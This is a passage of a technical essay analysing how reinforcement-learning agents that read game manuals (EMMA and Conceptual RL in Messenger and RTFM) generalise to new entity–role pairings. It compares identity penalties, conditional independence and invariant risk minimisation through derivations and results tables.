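The obvious difference is the curriculum, which started the original EMMA on stage 1. Peng and colleagues state that they trained from scratch, and Nguyen and Lee label the row with the 45% figure "w/o curriculum". *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021) makes this explanation more plausible. It argues from EMMA's poor stage 3 results that EMMA learns to match descriptions to entities through its stage 1 training, not from how the entities move. If so, an EMMA that skipped stage 1 would have missed the training that normally teaches it to ground the text.

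The missing curriculum doesn't fully explain why Peng and colleagues' EMMA failed at test. Wang and Narasimhan tried training EMMA directly on stage 2 and reported "very poor performance", and *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* also found that EMMA "cannot learn anything" there without a curriculum. Ding and colleagues designed a staged curriculum for EnDi, their two-agent model, with millions of training steps in each stage. But Peng and colleagues' EMMA won 96% of its training games without a curriculum. If the missing curriculum were the only change, EMMA should have failed in training too.

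So their EMMA must have differed in some other way, and longer training is one possibility. Wang and Narasimhan allow up to 48 hours for stage 2 on a single graphics card, while Peng and colleagues report 30 million steps, and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. With enough steps, EMMA might get past the early period in which every entity has the same vector and the policy can only guess, but still arrive at a poor solution. The 44 training games can be told apart without matching every description to the right entity, so a model that learned a partly wrong lookup could win nearly all of them and then fail unpredictably on new ones. The standard deviation of 12 points, 20 times the original, is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

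A new implementation could also have changed the result. Wang and Narasimhan kept the version of each model that won the most validation games, which favours models that handle new roles. Peng and colleagues don't say in their main text how they chose which version to test, or whether their EMMA kept the pretrained language model, which Wang and Narasimhan found critical because the manuals use so many names for each entity.

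The June 2021 change to the stage 2 test is a less likely cause, because EMMA's win rate was 79% in the paper's first version and 85% in the published one, both well above 45%.

Peng and colleagues do not mention the 85% figure or discuss why their own figure is so much lower. Their results support a narrower claim than the one they make, namely that Conceptual RL generalises much better when both models start stage 2 from scratch in their setup. That is useful in practice, because a curriculum takes extra work to design and isn't always available. But they don't show that penalising identity improves on the best EMMA agent. Testing that would require training both models with and without stage 1, in the same code and for the same number of steps.

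*Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* takes a different approach, dividing the work between a manager, which reads the manual and sets subgoals, and a worker, which carries them out. It reports a 93% win rate on the stage 2 test, compared with 85% for EMMA with its curriculum. Its win rate in stage 3 was only 13%, well below Conceptual RL's 32%.

### What do the penalties contribute?

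Peng and colleagues' ablation avoids the problem with the EMMA baseline. They trained Conceptual RL with the same encoder but neither penalty. They report that its performance fell to about the level of the earlier methods in both Messenger and RTFM, most clearly in generalisation. The multi-level encoder evidently could not produce the gains by itself.

They present this comparison as learning curves and remove both penalties at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Most of the benefit might come from CLUB removing identity, or from the bottleneck discarding irrelevant words and adding noise, a common way to reduce overfitting. Even the benefit of CLUB could come partly from noise. When Cheng and colleagues used it to train a classifier of handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.12% with exact probabilities and 1.06% with a learned predictor and randomly sampled pairs. They suggest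 the less exact version did slightly better because it added randomness.

The RTFM results also suggest that the method has benefits unrelated to the identity–role shortcut, because identity carries almost no information about role in RTFM, so there is no shortcut to remove.

Peng and colleagues trained Conceptual RL and txt2π on the simplest version of RTFM and on harder ones. They also further trained the models from the simplest version on each harder version. All figures are average win rates over five seeds.

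| RTFM version | txt2π, from scratch | Conceptual RL, from scratch | txt2π, after simplest version | Conceptual RL, after simplest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84% | 93% | n/a | n/a |
| Moving monsters | 26% | 36% | 85% | 89% |
| Several monsters per team | 25% | 33% | 82% | 96% |
| Natural language | 45% | 38% | 78% | 97% |
| All three changes | 23% | 16% | 40% | 86% |

Conceptual RL was much better than txt2π at building on earlier training. In the hardest version, it won 86% of games after a single earlier stage, while txt2π won 40%. It also used fewer steps, with 30 million instead of 100 million for training from scratch and 30 million instead of 50 million for further training. Without the earlier stage, it did no better than txt2π on the hardest version, so it needed some curriculum there, though it hadn't needed one in Messenger.

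These gains in learning speed and transfer are useful, but they aren't zero-shot results because the models trained on each new version before the final measurement. Also, none of the versions gives an entity a role it never had before.

The user must also choose the number of lookups in advance, which sets the number of concepts per entity. Peng and colleagues count two relevant concepts in RTFM: whether a monster is the target and whether a tool is useful. They tried one to four concepts on both the simplest and hardest versions of the game. Performance was clearly worse with one, while using three or four slowed training slightly but left the final win rate about the same. They recommend choosing a larger number when the right one is unknown. This seems reasonable for RTFM, but extra concepts also leave more room for identity information, and the test measured only how well the agents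 played, not how much of that information remained.

### Is identity still in the concepts?

To see what the encoder had learned, Peng and colleagues plotted 1,000 concept vectors from RTFM games using t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. The vectors formed four clusters, which matched the target monster, the decoy monsters, the useful tool and the useless tools. Colouring the points by entity showed that different entities with the same role were in the same cluster.

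This is good evidence that the concepts capture roles, but weaker evidence that they contain no identity. A t-SNE plot reduces many dimensions to two and mostly shows the largest differences, so the policy could still use a small but consistent trace of each entity's name that the plot doesn't show. The plots also cover only RTFM, although the text refers to plots for both games. In Messenger, the encoder is more likely to mix identity and role because they are correlated in training.

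To test directly whether the penalty removes identity, one could freeze the trained encoder, collect concepts from Messenger games and train a separate classifier to name the entity behind each one. If the twelve entities were equally common, a blind guess would be right one time in twelve. A concept that contained only the role would allow one correct guess in eight, because each role belongs to eight entities in the training games. Accuracy well above one in eight would show that the penalty had left some identity information in the concepts. Running the same classifier on EMMA's vectors would show how much the penalty had removed.

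Peng and colleagues report no such test. They refer readers to appendices for the separate effect of each penalty and for the values of α₁ and α₂, but the public preprint ends with its reference list, and the conference's page for the paper lists neither an appendix nor code. Anyone who wanted to run these checks would probably have to rebuild the method from the equations and guess the penalty weights and the predictor's training schedule.

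## When does removing identity remove the role as well?

Conceptual RL's penalty on identity is lowest when a concept reveals nothing about which entity it describes. Peng and colleagues write that concepts must be independent of entities to stay the same across games. But in Messenger's training games, an entity's role is a clue to its identity. If an entity is the goal, it can't be any of the entities that are never the goal in training. A penalty strong enough to make concepts fully independent of identity would therefore have to remove some information about the role.

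### How much identity does a role reveal?

Let e be an entity's identity, r its role and c its concept. Suppose the concept determines the role, so that someone who knows c also knows r. The proof then takes three lines:

```
I(e;c) = I(e;c,r)               because c already determines r
       = I(e;r) + I(e;c | r)    by the chain rule for mutual information
       ≥ I(e;r)                 because I(e;c | r) is never negative
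```

I(e;r) depends only on the training games, so no encoder can change it. A concept that fully specifies the role must therefore contain at least that much information about identity. The other term, I(e;c | r), is the information about identity that the concept contains beyond the role, such as a trace of the entity's name.

The minimum leak depends on how many roles each entity has in training. The table assumes three equally common roles. Its last column gives the best possible accuracy when guessing an entity's role from a concept fully independent of identity.

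| Roles per entity in training | Minimum leak, I(e;r) | Best accuracy with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | log₂ 3 − log₂ 3 = 0 bits | 100% |
| Two, equally often, with the missing role spread evenly over the entities | log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.585 bits | 67% |
| One | log₂ 3 − 0 ≈ 1.585 bits | 33% |

Removing identity need not remove the role if every entity has every role equally often, because a plain role label is then already independent of identity. If every entity has only one role, identity determines the role, so a concept that contains no information about identity also contains none about the role.

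With two roles per entity, and concepts independent of identity, a policy that guesses a role from a single concept is right at most 67% of the time. The entities that share a concept are the same mixture as in the training data overall, so whichever role the policy guesses, a third of them never have it. A policy that sees all the concepts on the grid may do better by elimination.

The case with two roles per entity is an idealised version of Messenger. Learning that something is the goal narrows twelve candidate entities to eight, which gives log₂(12/8) ≈ 0.585 bits of information. The real game differs slightly because the split may not hold out the enemy role, and the look-alikes in stage 3 make enemies more common than the other roles.

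### Why a soft penalty can still help

Conceptual RL doesn't require independence. The weight on its penalty, α₁, lets the encoder keep some identity information if the reward is worth it.

Suppose a full role encoding leaks 0.585 bits, and a fully independent concept would make the agent lose 0.5 points of reward per game by misreading roles. The independent concept has the lower loss only if α₁ × 0.585 is more than 0.5, so the weight α₁ must be above about 0.85. Below that, stating the role is better than erasing it, although partly blurring it might be better still. Keeping a name adds no reward, so even a small α₁ favours removing it. There should therefore be a range of α₁ values at which minimising the loss removes names but keeps roles.

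Peng and colleagues' agent was probably in that range. It won nearly all its training games in stages 1 and 2, which would have been hard if its concepts had badly blurred the roles. If its concepts specified the roles, they also carried at least half a bit of information about identity, so the penalty never achieved the independence required in the paper.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) analyzes this kind of trade-off in general and derives which combinations of accuracy and invariance a representation can reach, exactly for regression and partially for classification. A researcher can use these limits to check whether an existing method has reached the best possible trade-off or could still improve.

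If the concept is a clean role label, a third of the shuffled pairs that CLUB scores combine an entity with a role it never has in training. The true probability of these pairs is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so CLUB's estimate of the leak is infinite, although the real value is 0.585 bits.

A trained predictor would normally give such pairs a small probability instead of zero. If it gave each missing role 1% and split the rest evenly between the other two, the estimate would be about 1.9 bits, still more than three times the true value. The excess comes from the held-out pairings, which the test depends on. A modest-looking weight may therefore penalize the role more than intended.

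### Comparing only entities with the same role

The proof suggests a different penalty. Since I(e;r) is unavoidable, training could penalise only the other term and aim for:

```
I(e;c | r) = 0
```

Under this condition, someone who already knows an entity's role must learn nothing more from the concept about which entity it is. For example, if a dog and a bird are both goals, their concepts should look alike. A plain role label meets the condition exactly, however strongly identity and role are correlated, but a concept with one number for "goal" and another for "dog" doesn't.

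The condition also avoids infinite estimates. If CLUB shuffled concepts only among entities with the same role, a clean role label would be equally probable in matched and shuffled pairs, so the estimate would be zero. This shuffling would require each entity's role during training. Messenger's game engine has that information, but in many other environments someone would need to label the roles.

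However, when each entity always has the same role in training, the conditional penalty can't distinguish an encoder that reads the role from one that memorises it. For example, if the dog is always the goal, an encoder that reads "goal" in the manual and one that has memorised the dog's role produce the same concept in every training game, so both have I(e;c | r) = 0. This is the identification problem again, and no penalty calculated from the training values of e, r and c can solve it. If each role also belonged to only one entity, even using the entity's raw symbol as the concept would satisfy the condition.

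Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for linear models trained on data from several environments. If the spurious features don't vary between the environments, it can be impossible to identify the stable features even with unlimited data.

Messenger's training games are less extreme, since each entity has two roles, but they still contain no example of the dog as a goal. The penalty can make the encoder produce similar concepts for the eight entities that appear as goals. Whether it treats the other four the same way depends on how it learned to produce those concepts. It probably will if it recognises the word "target", but may not if it only tells familiar manuals apart.

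### What the causal structure implies

The choice between the two kinds of independence depends on what causes what in the data, according to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They study a predictor f that estimates a label Y from an input X, and a variable Z that should not affect the prediction. The predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing Z never changes the prediction:

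```
f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))    for all values z and z′
```

X(z) is what the input would have been if Z had been z, with everything else left alone. In Messenger, Z is identity and Y is role. Replacing the dog with a mage on the grid and in the manual, without changing its role, should leave the concept unchanged.

Ordinary data rarely contain both versions of an input, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a researcher can check without them:

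- If the label causes the input, the predictions of an invariant predictor are independent of Z among examples with the same label. A film's star rating, for example, shapes the words of the review.
- If the input causes the label, and Z and the label are correlated through a hidden common cause, the predictions are independent of Z overall. The text of a product review, for example, affects how many readers mark it as helpful.
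- If the input causes the label, and the correlation comes from which examples entered the dataset, the predictions are again independent of Z given the label, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

Messenger fits the case where the label causes the input. The game assigns a role, and a sentence in the manual states it. Crowd workers wrote these sentences by paraphrasing prompts, as Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan explain, so the role came before the words. Under the theory, the concept should therefore be independent of identity given the role, while Peng and colleagues' penalty pushes it towards independence overall. Veitch and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and a concept is only loosely a prediction of a role. But the mismatch arises for the same reason as in the proof above, because even a perfect prediction of the role is correlated with identity.

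For other agents, the direction of causation can be reversed. When someone tells a robot that glass goes in the red bin, the instruction makes the red bin the glass bin. Independence overall may then be the right condition if, as Veitch and colleagues' analysis assumes, the relevant part of the input is not itself correlated with Z. If most past instructions assigned glass to the red bin, that assumption fails, and they warn that their method would discard more information than necessary.

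They tested both penalties on text classifiers. In one experiment, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry a meaningless signal correlated with the star rating. With the matching, conditional penalty, switching the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and that penalty could make predictions stable only by greatly reducing accuracy on ordinary reviews.

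In another experiment, the classifier predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, and the review's sentiment was the spurious feature. The unconditional penalty made the classifier *more* sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. The unconditional penalty worked best when the task was to predict helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label. Both results fit the theory, which makes them stronger evidence than if the conditional penalty had simply won.

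Veitch and colleagues point out that meeting the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance. The condition applies to averages over the data, while counterfactual invariance must hold for every individual input, and the training data may lack some values of Z. They also show when an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance across possible test distributions. One requirement is *overlap*, which means that any value of Z that occurs with one label must also occur with another. Messenger's entities meet this requirement because each has two roles, but an entity with a single role would not.

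### Experiments with correlated attributes

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) compares the two penalties directly. The goal is a representation with a separate part for each attribute of an input. The paper proves that if two attributes are correlated, forcing their parts to be independent makes at least one part lose information about its attribute.

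In their simplest example, a linear model has to recover two numbers with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements. The table gives the share of variation each model explained.

| Constraint in training | Correlation still 0.8 | Correlation removed at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Full independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independence given either attribute | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a constraint, the model used the correlation to compensate for noise, then lost accuracy when the correlation disappeared. Enforcing full independence did worse than no constraint in both conditions. Enforcing conditional independence lowered accuracy by one point in training and did not lower it at test.

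For images, there is no formula for the best solution, so Funke and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, against the encoder:

1. Select examples with the same value of one attribute.
2. Keep the part of each representation for that attribute, and swap the remaining parts between examples.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the swapped representations from the originals.
4. Train the encoder to make them indistinguishable.

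In Messenger, step 1 would mean selecting only goals, and step 2 would pair one goal's concept with another goal's identity.

They tested this on photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The correlation between gender and smiling was again 0.8, and the model had to predict both. These are its error rates for each combination.

| Penalty | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
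|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Unconditional | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Conditional | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

The unconditional penalty reduced errors on the rare combinations but greatly increased them on the common ones. If all four combinations were equally common, the error rate would be about 23% without a penalty, 22% with the unconditional penalty and 16% with the conditional one.

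Requiring labels for every attribute is demanding, but Funke and colleagues found that the conditional penalty still did better than the alternatives when they removed many of the labels. CMID, the method Dunion, McInroe and colleagues introduce in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses no labels. It reduces the information that each feature of the representation shares with the others, given that feature's previous value and the agent's previous action.

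CMID was tested on agents that learned to control simulated bodies from images. Each task had two versions of the body, which needed different policies. One version was blue in 95% of its training episodes, and the other was green in 95% of its own. The colours were reversed after training. Without any further training, agents using CMID earned an average return 77% higher than agents using the same algorithm without it.

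On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, an unconditional version of the penalty did worse than CMID both in training and after the colours changed. The penalty's weight also mattered, as the trade-off above would suggest. The agent struggled to learn a good policy when the weight was too high. With too low a weight, it generalised worse and also did worse in training, apparently because it had trouble learning the rare colour combinations. CMID increased running time by 67% on average.

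CMID could plausibly work in Messenger. Roles stay the same throughout a game, so a role feature's previous value would reveal the current role. But CMID separates features without removing any. The policy would still receive a feature for "dog" alongside the one for "goal", and could learn a rule that uses both.

None of these experiments fully reproduces a held-out role. With a correlation of 0.8 between two balanced attributes, about one photograph in ten has a rare combination, and in Dunion and colleagues' tasks one episode in twenty has the unusual colour, whereas Messenger's training games have no examples of the held-out pairings. The experiments show that a conditional penalty helps a model learn more from a few exceptions, which is easier than learning without any. In Dunion and colleagues' closest test, the agent faced 216 colours it had never seen, and CMID raised the average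 return from 220 to 692. But those colours were new, whereas the dog in Messenger is familiar and the agent has already had the chance to learn that it is never the goal.

### Movement can bring the problem back

Conditioning on role solves the conflict between identity and role, but the same conflict can arise with anything else the agent needs to know. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of recognising people's activities from sensor data. Some people stroll and others walk briskly. If the penalty compares everyone who is walking and removes whatever identifies the person, it also removes information about pace, which helps to tell a brisk walk from a run.

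Movement patterns could have this effect in Messenger. If the concept states both the role r and the movement m, the earlier proof gives:

```
I(e;c | r) ≥ I(e;m | r)
```

Suppose that each entity, when it is the goal, has only two of the three movement patterns, equally often, and that each pattern is missing for the same number of entities. The minimum leak is again 0.585 bits, this time after conditioning on role. A strong penalty would then remove some of the information about movement, which the agent needs to dodge a chasing enemy or tell look-alikes apart. This kind of correlation occurs in Zhang and colleagues' training games, where the mage never stands still.

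One remedy is to compare only entities that share both a role and a movement pattern. Hu and Chen can't do this directly because their datasets have no labels for variations such as pace. Their method instead alternates between clustering the representation and applying the conditional penalty within each cluster. They show that the penalty can destroy information when a cluster mixes different variations, but not when one variation is split across several clusters. Across seven datasets, the method was on average 7.8% more accurate than the best competing method.

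Grouping entities by both role and movement would leave fewer in each group. This would be a drawback in Messenger, which has only twelve entities, because an entity alone in its group can't be compared with any others.

*CAD-VAE* (2025), a method for fairer image models, puts the information shared by the target attribute and the sensitive attribute into a separate part of the representation, so the other two parts don't have to hold it. Extra terms in the loss discourage the shared part from absorbing everything. Anyone applying a similar design to Messenger would still have to decide whether to give the policy the shared part, since it would contain some of the role information.

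### Keeping enough information to act

A representation can also lose the role when nobody is trying to remove identity. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's representation as *sufficient* for the best policy if any two states with the same representation require the same behaviour. A stricter condition, that every action has the same long-run value in both states, guarantees that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, can find the best policy.

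An encoder is insufficient if, for example, it produces the same concepts for two Messenger games with identical grids but swapped roles. The policy must then act the same way in both games, and training it further can't help.

Rakelly and colleagues study objectives that *maximise* mutual information, the reverse of a penalty on identity. Researchers often use these objectives to train an encoder before or alongside the policy. Here Z is the representation, A is the action, t is the current time step and k is the number of steps into the future.

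| Objective | Information it maximises | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z at t+1; Z at t, A at t) | Yes |
| State-only | I(Z at t+k; Z at t) | No |
| Inverse | I(A at t; Z at t+k, given Z at t) | No |

The inverse objective keeps whatever helps identify which action the agent took, so it can drop things the agent doesn't control. Rakelly and colleagues showed this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained policies on their representations. With the inverse objective, the representation recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and scored lower.

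The state-only objective failed in a version of the game where the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action set the gripper's state, so its current state did not help predict its future state. The representation distinguished an open gripper from a closed one no better than chance.

In Messenger, the agent's own change of position usually reveals its action, so an encoder trained only on the inverse objective could ignore the entities and their roles. The forward objective is the only one with a guarantee of sufficiency, and it would be safer if the state included the manual. But it preserves everything predictable, whether or not the task needs it, so it would also keep the entities' identities (their symbols and names).

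Rakelly and colleagues also measured how accurately they could recover the fruit and the gripper from each frozen representation. A similar test in Messenger would show whether a penalty on identity had also removed information about role. A classifier could predict the role from frozen concepts, first for the training pairings and then for the held-out ones. Low accuracy on the training pairings would mean that the penalty had erased part of the role. High accuracy on those pairings but low accuracy on held-out ones, such as the dog as the goal, would mean that the encoder had kept the role only for the pairings seen in training.

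## What do causal models and training across environments add?

Conceptual RL can penalise identity only because Peng and colleagues chose in advance to remove it. Another family of methods uses the data to determine what to remove. These methods need training data from several *environments* (sets of games collected under different conditions), and they search for relations that hold in all of them. If dogs are usually goals in one set of games but less often in another, while the manual is right in both, the manual is the safer cue.

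*Invariant prediction* starts from an idea in causal inference, that when one thing causes another, the relation between them should stay the same while other parts of the system change. It then reasons in reverse, treating any relation that stays the same across environments as possibly causal.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Its two environments differ only in the amount of noise. The coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, while the coefficient for X₂ alone changes from 0.952 to 0.976, which shows that X₂ is not a cause of Y. Ordinary regression on both variables would put more than 90% of the weight on X₂ because it tracks Y more closely.

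A feature can reliably predict reward without causing it. In Messenger, the designer assigns each entity a role and the description is based on that role, so editing the description would not change the reward. But role words go with the same roles in every game, which is all an agent needs to infer an entity's role from its description.

### Two sets of games about a dog

An example game has one entity, either a dog or a mage, whose role is goal or enemy. In environment A, the dog is the goal in 90% of its games, and the mage is the goal in 10% of its games. In environment B, the figures are 60% and 40%. The manual is always right, and the learner has to predict the role.

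Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. R_e is the prediction error in environment e:

```
minimise over Φ and w:   Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)
subject to:              w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ
                         in every training environment e
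```

Without the constraint, this is ordinary training on the pooled data. The constraint rules out a representation that contains only identity, because the correct probability that a dog is the goal is 90% in A and 60% in B, and no single w gives both.

This holds only if the error R_e scores predicted probabilities, as the usual logarithmic loss does. If R_e only counts wrong answers, "the dog is the goal" is the best identity-based rule in both environments because it is right more than half the time in each, so the constraint doesn't exclude it.

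The constraint is hard to enforce because every candidate Φ requires solving another optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead. They fix w at 1 and measure how much the error in each environment would change if w moved slightly:

```
Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]
```

A slope of zero means w = 1 is already the best choice there. The table applies this to three predictors. Each computes a score that rises with the predicted chance of goal. The identity input is +1 for a dog and −1 for a mage, and the manual input is +1 for goal and −1 for enemy.

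| Score | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × identity (the best single value for the pooled data) | 10% | 40% | 0.054 |
| 10 × manual | 0% | 0% | less than 0.00001 |
| 10 × manual + 3 × identity | 0% | 0% | less than 0.00001 |

IRM rejects the predictor in the first row, but so does ordinary training, because using the manual gives a much lower error. The predictor in the last row is the difficult case, because it still uses identity but makes no mistakes in either environment, so its penalty is also almost zero.

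The predictor also gets every pairing of entity and role right, so its use of identity does no harm until the text becomes less clear. If an unfamiliar word for "enemy" produces a manual input of −0.2 instead of −1, a dog's score is −2 + 3 = 1, and it gives the dog a 73% chance of being the goal.

### When the manual is always right

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues analyse almost exactly this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). In their setup, the stable feature fully determines the label, and the spurious feature agrees with the label at a different rate in each environment. Many classifiers that use both features make no training errors, and all of them satisfy IRM's constraint. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, doesn't help.

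Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this in the imagined conversation between two students that ends their paper. The students conclude that ordinary training is especially useful when some predictor can reach zero error, although it may need data from many environments.

Ahuja and colleagues propose combining invariance with an information bottleneck, as Conceptual RL does. In the dog example, a score based only on the manual takes two values and carries 1 bit. The mixed score takes four values, depending on whether identity and manual agree, and carries about 1.8 bits in the pooled data. A bottleneck therefore favours the manual alone. Ahuja and colleagues' proofs concern linear classifiers, but they give some independent support for the same combination in Peng and colleagues' method.

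The proofs also require the stable features to cover the same range in training and testing. Without that overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success on linear classification. Messenger roughly meets this requirement because all three roles occur in training, though the test descriptions use new wording.

### What would count as an environment in Messenger?

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, in their imagined conversation, treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. For a game with manuals, each role assignment would naturally be one environment. The dog might be the message in one and the enemy in another, so no rule based on its identity alone would be best in both.

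Splitting the games at random would not remove this shortcut, because each part would have the same link between identity and role. Splitting them by who wrote the descriptions would vary the language but probably not the link. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting data on arbitrary variables can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

Held-out roles are a problem even with the best division of the games into environments. If goal is the dog's held-out role, the dog is never the goal in any training environment, however the games are divided. The relation "a dog is never the goal" is therefore invariant, and an invariance test would accept it for the same reason it accepts the manual.

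IRM might still help indirectly. The dog's link with the other two roles varies between environments, so a network might learn to ignore the dog's identity, which would also remove the "never the goal" rule. But a network could still use that rule alone without incurring a penalty, which fits Zhou, Li and colleagues' result on spurious features that don't vary between environments.

Recognising each training game from its manual and recalling what to do would satisfy IRM's constraint too, because that strategy makes no training errors.

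### How many environments does IRM need?

When the stable cue is noisy, the number of environments matters. For linear models with d input numbers and a representation of rank r (roughly, r independent features), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided that training includes more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. If the input has 12 numbers about identity and three about role, and the representation has rank 3, this guarantee requires more than 17 environments. In their experiments, two or three were often enough.

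Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a linear model in which both stable and spurious features are noisy signs of the label. IRM succeeds if there are more environments than spurious features, so 12 spurious features would require 13 environments. With 12 or fewer, a weighted mixture of the spurious features can have the same relation to the label in every training environment. A predictor that uses this mixture satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the correct predictor, so IRM selects it.

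Their result for nonlinear models is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training inputs fall outside that region. But in a sufficiently different environment it relies on the spurious features as an ordinary model would, and if the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough, it is wrong on nearly every input.

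A held-out pairing could lie in such an unfamiliar region. An encoder might ignore the dog's identity in every training game where the dog is the enemy or the message but still use it when the manual describes the dog as the goal, and no training game would reveal this.

### Does IRM beat ordinary training in experiments?

The standard test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test.

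| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM clearly works here, but the conditions are unlike Messenger's. Colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a model has to give up training accuracy to ignore colour. The equivalent in Messenger would be a manual that is wrong in a quarter of games. According to Ahuja and colleagues, IRM does no better than ordinary training when shape fully determines the label, as a correct manual determines the role.

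The result also depends on how researchers choose settings such as λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. With settings chosen using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. On Colored MNIST, averaged over tests on each environment, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With settings chosen using data from the test environment, ordinary training scored 58.5% on Colored MNIST and IRM 70.2%.

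Messenger's validation games use the same held-out pairings as its test games. Tuning IRM on the validation games would therefore give it an advantage, and a good result would overstate how well it works when nobody knows which roles will change.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes these disappointing scores to penalties that raise the training error, and proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already fit the training data as well as possible. In the dog example, this would rule out sacrificing the manual, but if the penalty were IRM's, it still wouldn't separate the last two predictors in the table. A penalty on information about identity would separate them.

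*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports more progress on Colored MNIST. In the environment where the colours reverse, ordinary training scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5%, and the best of the 14 existing methods 27.6%. The paper's new method scored 59.9%. This is a large gain on the kind of reversal that matters here, but the test still used coloured digits.

### Invariant prediction for agents

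An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so it can't discard every variable that has no immediate effect on reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapts invariant prediction to this setting. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent's task, with states, actions, rewards and rules for how states change. In a *block MDP*, the agent sees an observation produced by a hidden state, and different environments can show the same hidden state differently. For instance, the camera might move while the room stays the same.

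They make three main assumptions:

- Each observation comes from only one hidden state, and all environments have the same hidden dynamics and reward.
- Variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and affect the reward only in the current step.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

The simpler of the two algorithms selects variables. It first uses invariant causal prediction, an earlier statistical method, to find the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment. It then applies the same method to each of those variables to find its causes, and repeats this until it finds no new variables. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the algorithm must also find their velocities, which determine later rewards. The algorithm handles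 only linear relations, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues train a network with two encoders, one for the shared state and one for environment-specific information. The network predicts the next observation and the reward. A classifier predicts the environment from the shared state, and the shared-state encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible.

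In a linear test with three training environments, variable selection found the two relevant variables out of three, and its error stayed at zero when the third variable took new values. The network version of the method predicted a simulated running robot more accurately against new background colours than models without the method. In a pole-balancing task, the spurious inputs were the true state multiplied by one or two in training and by three at test. Performance dropped much less for the agent trained with the method than for agents trained ordinarily or with IRM. The paper describes IRM as "very brittle to tune in practice".

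Messenger can fit this framework if the manual counts as part of the observation. Without the manual, the assumption about hidden states fails, since two games can have identical grids and different roles. But variable selection wouldn't work on the raw inputs, because the reward depends on the symbol and the text together and the algorithm would keep both as causes. The algorithm would need to be given the roles as variables, and finding the roles is the agent's main difficulty.

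The network version looks more promising. In stage 1, a grid that shows only roles always has one enemy, one message and one goal, so the training game can't be identified from it. A penalty on predicting the game from the whole grid would therefore not conflict with keeping the roles, unlike Conceptual RL's penalty on predicting the entity from a single concept. But an encoder that identified the game and output its memorised roles would also avoid the penalty, so the penalty couldn't guarantee success on new pairings.

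### Separating the parts of an instruction

Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, use language to decide how to divide up the hidden state. Their world model, WM3C, receives each instruction already split into components, such as the verb "push" and the object "puck". It gives each component its own block of the hidden state:

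```
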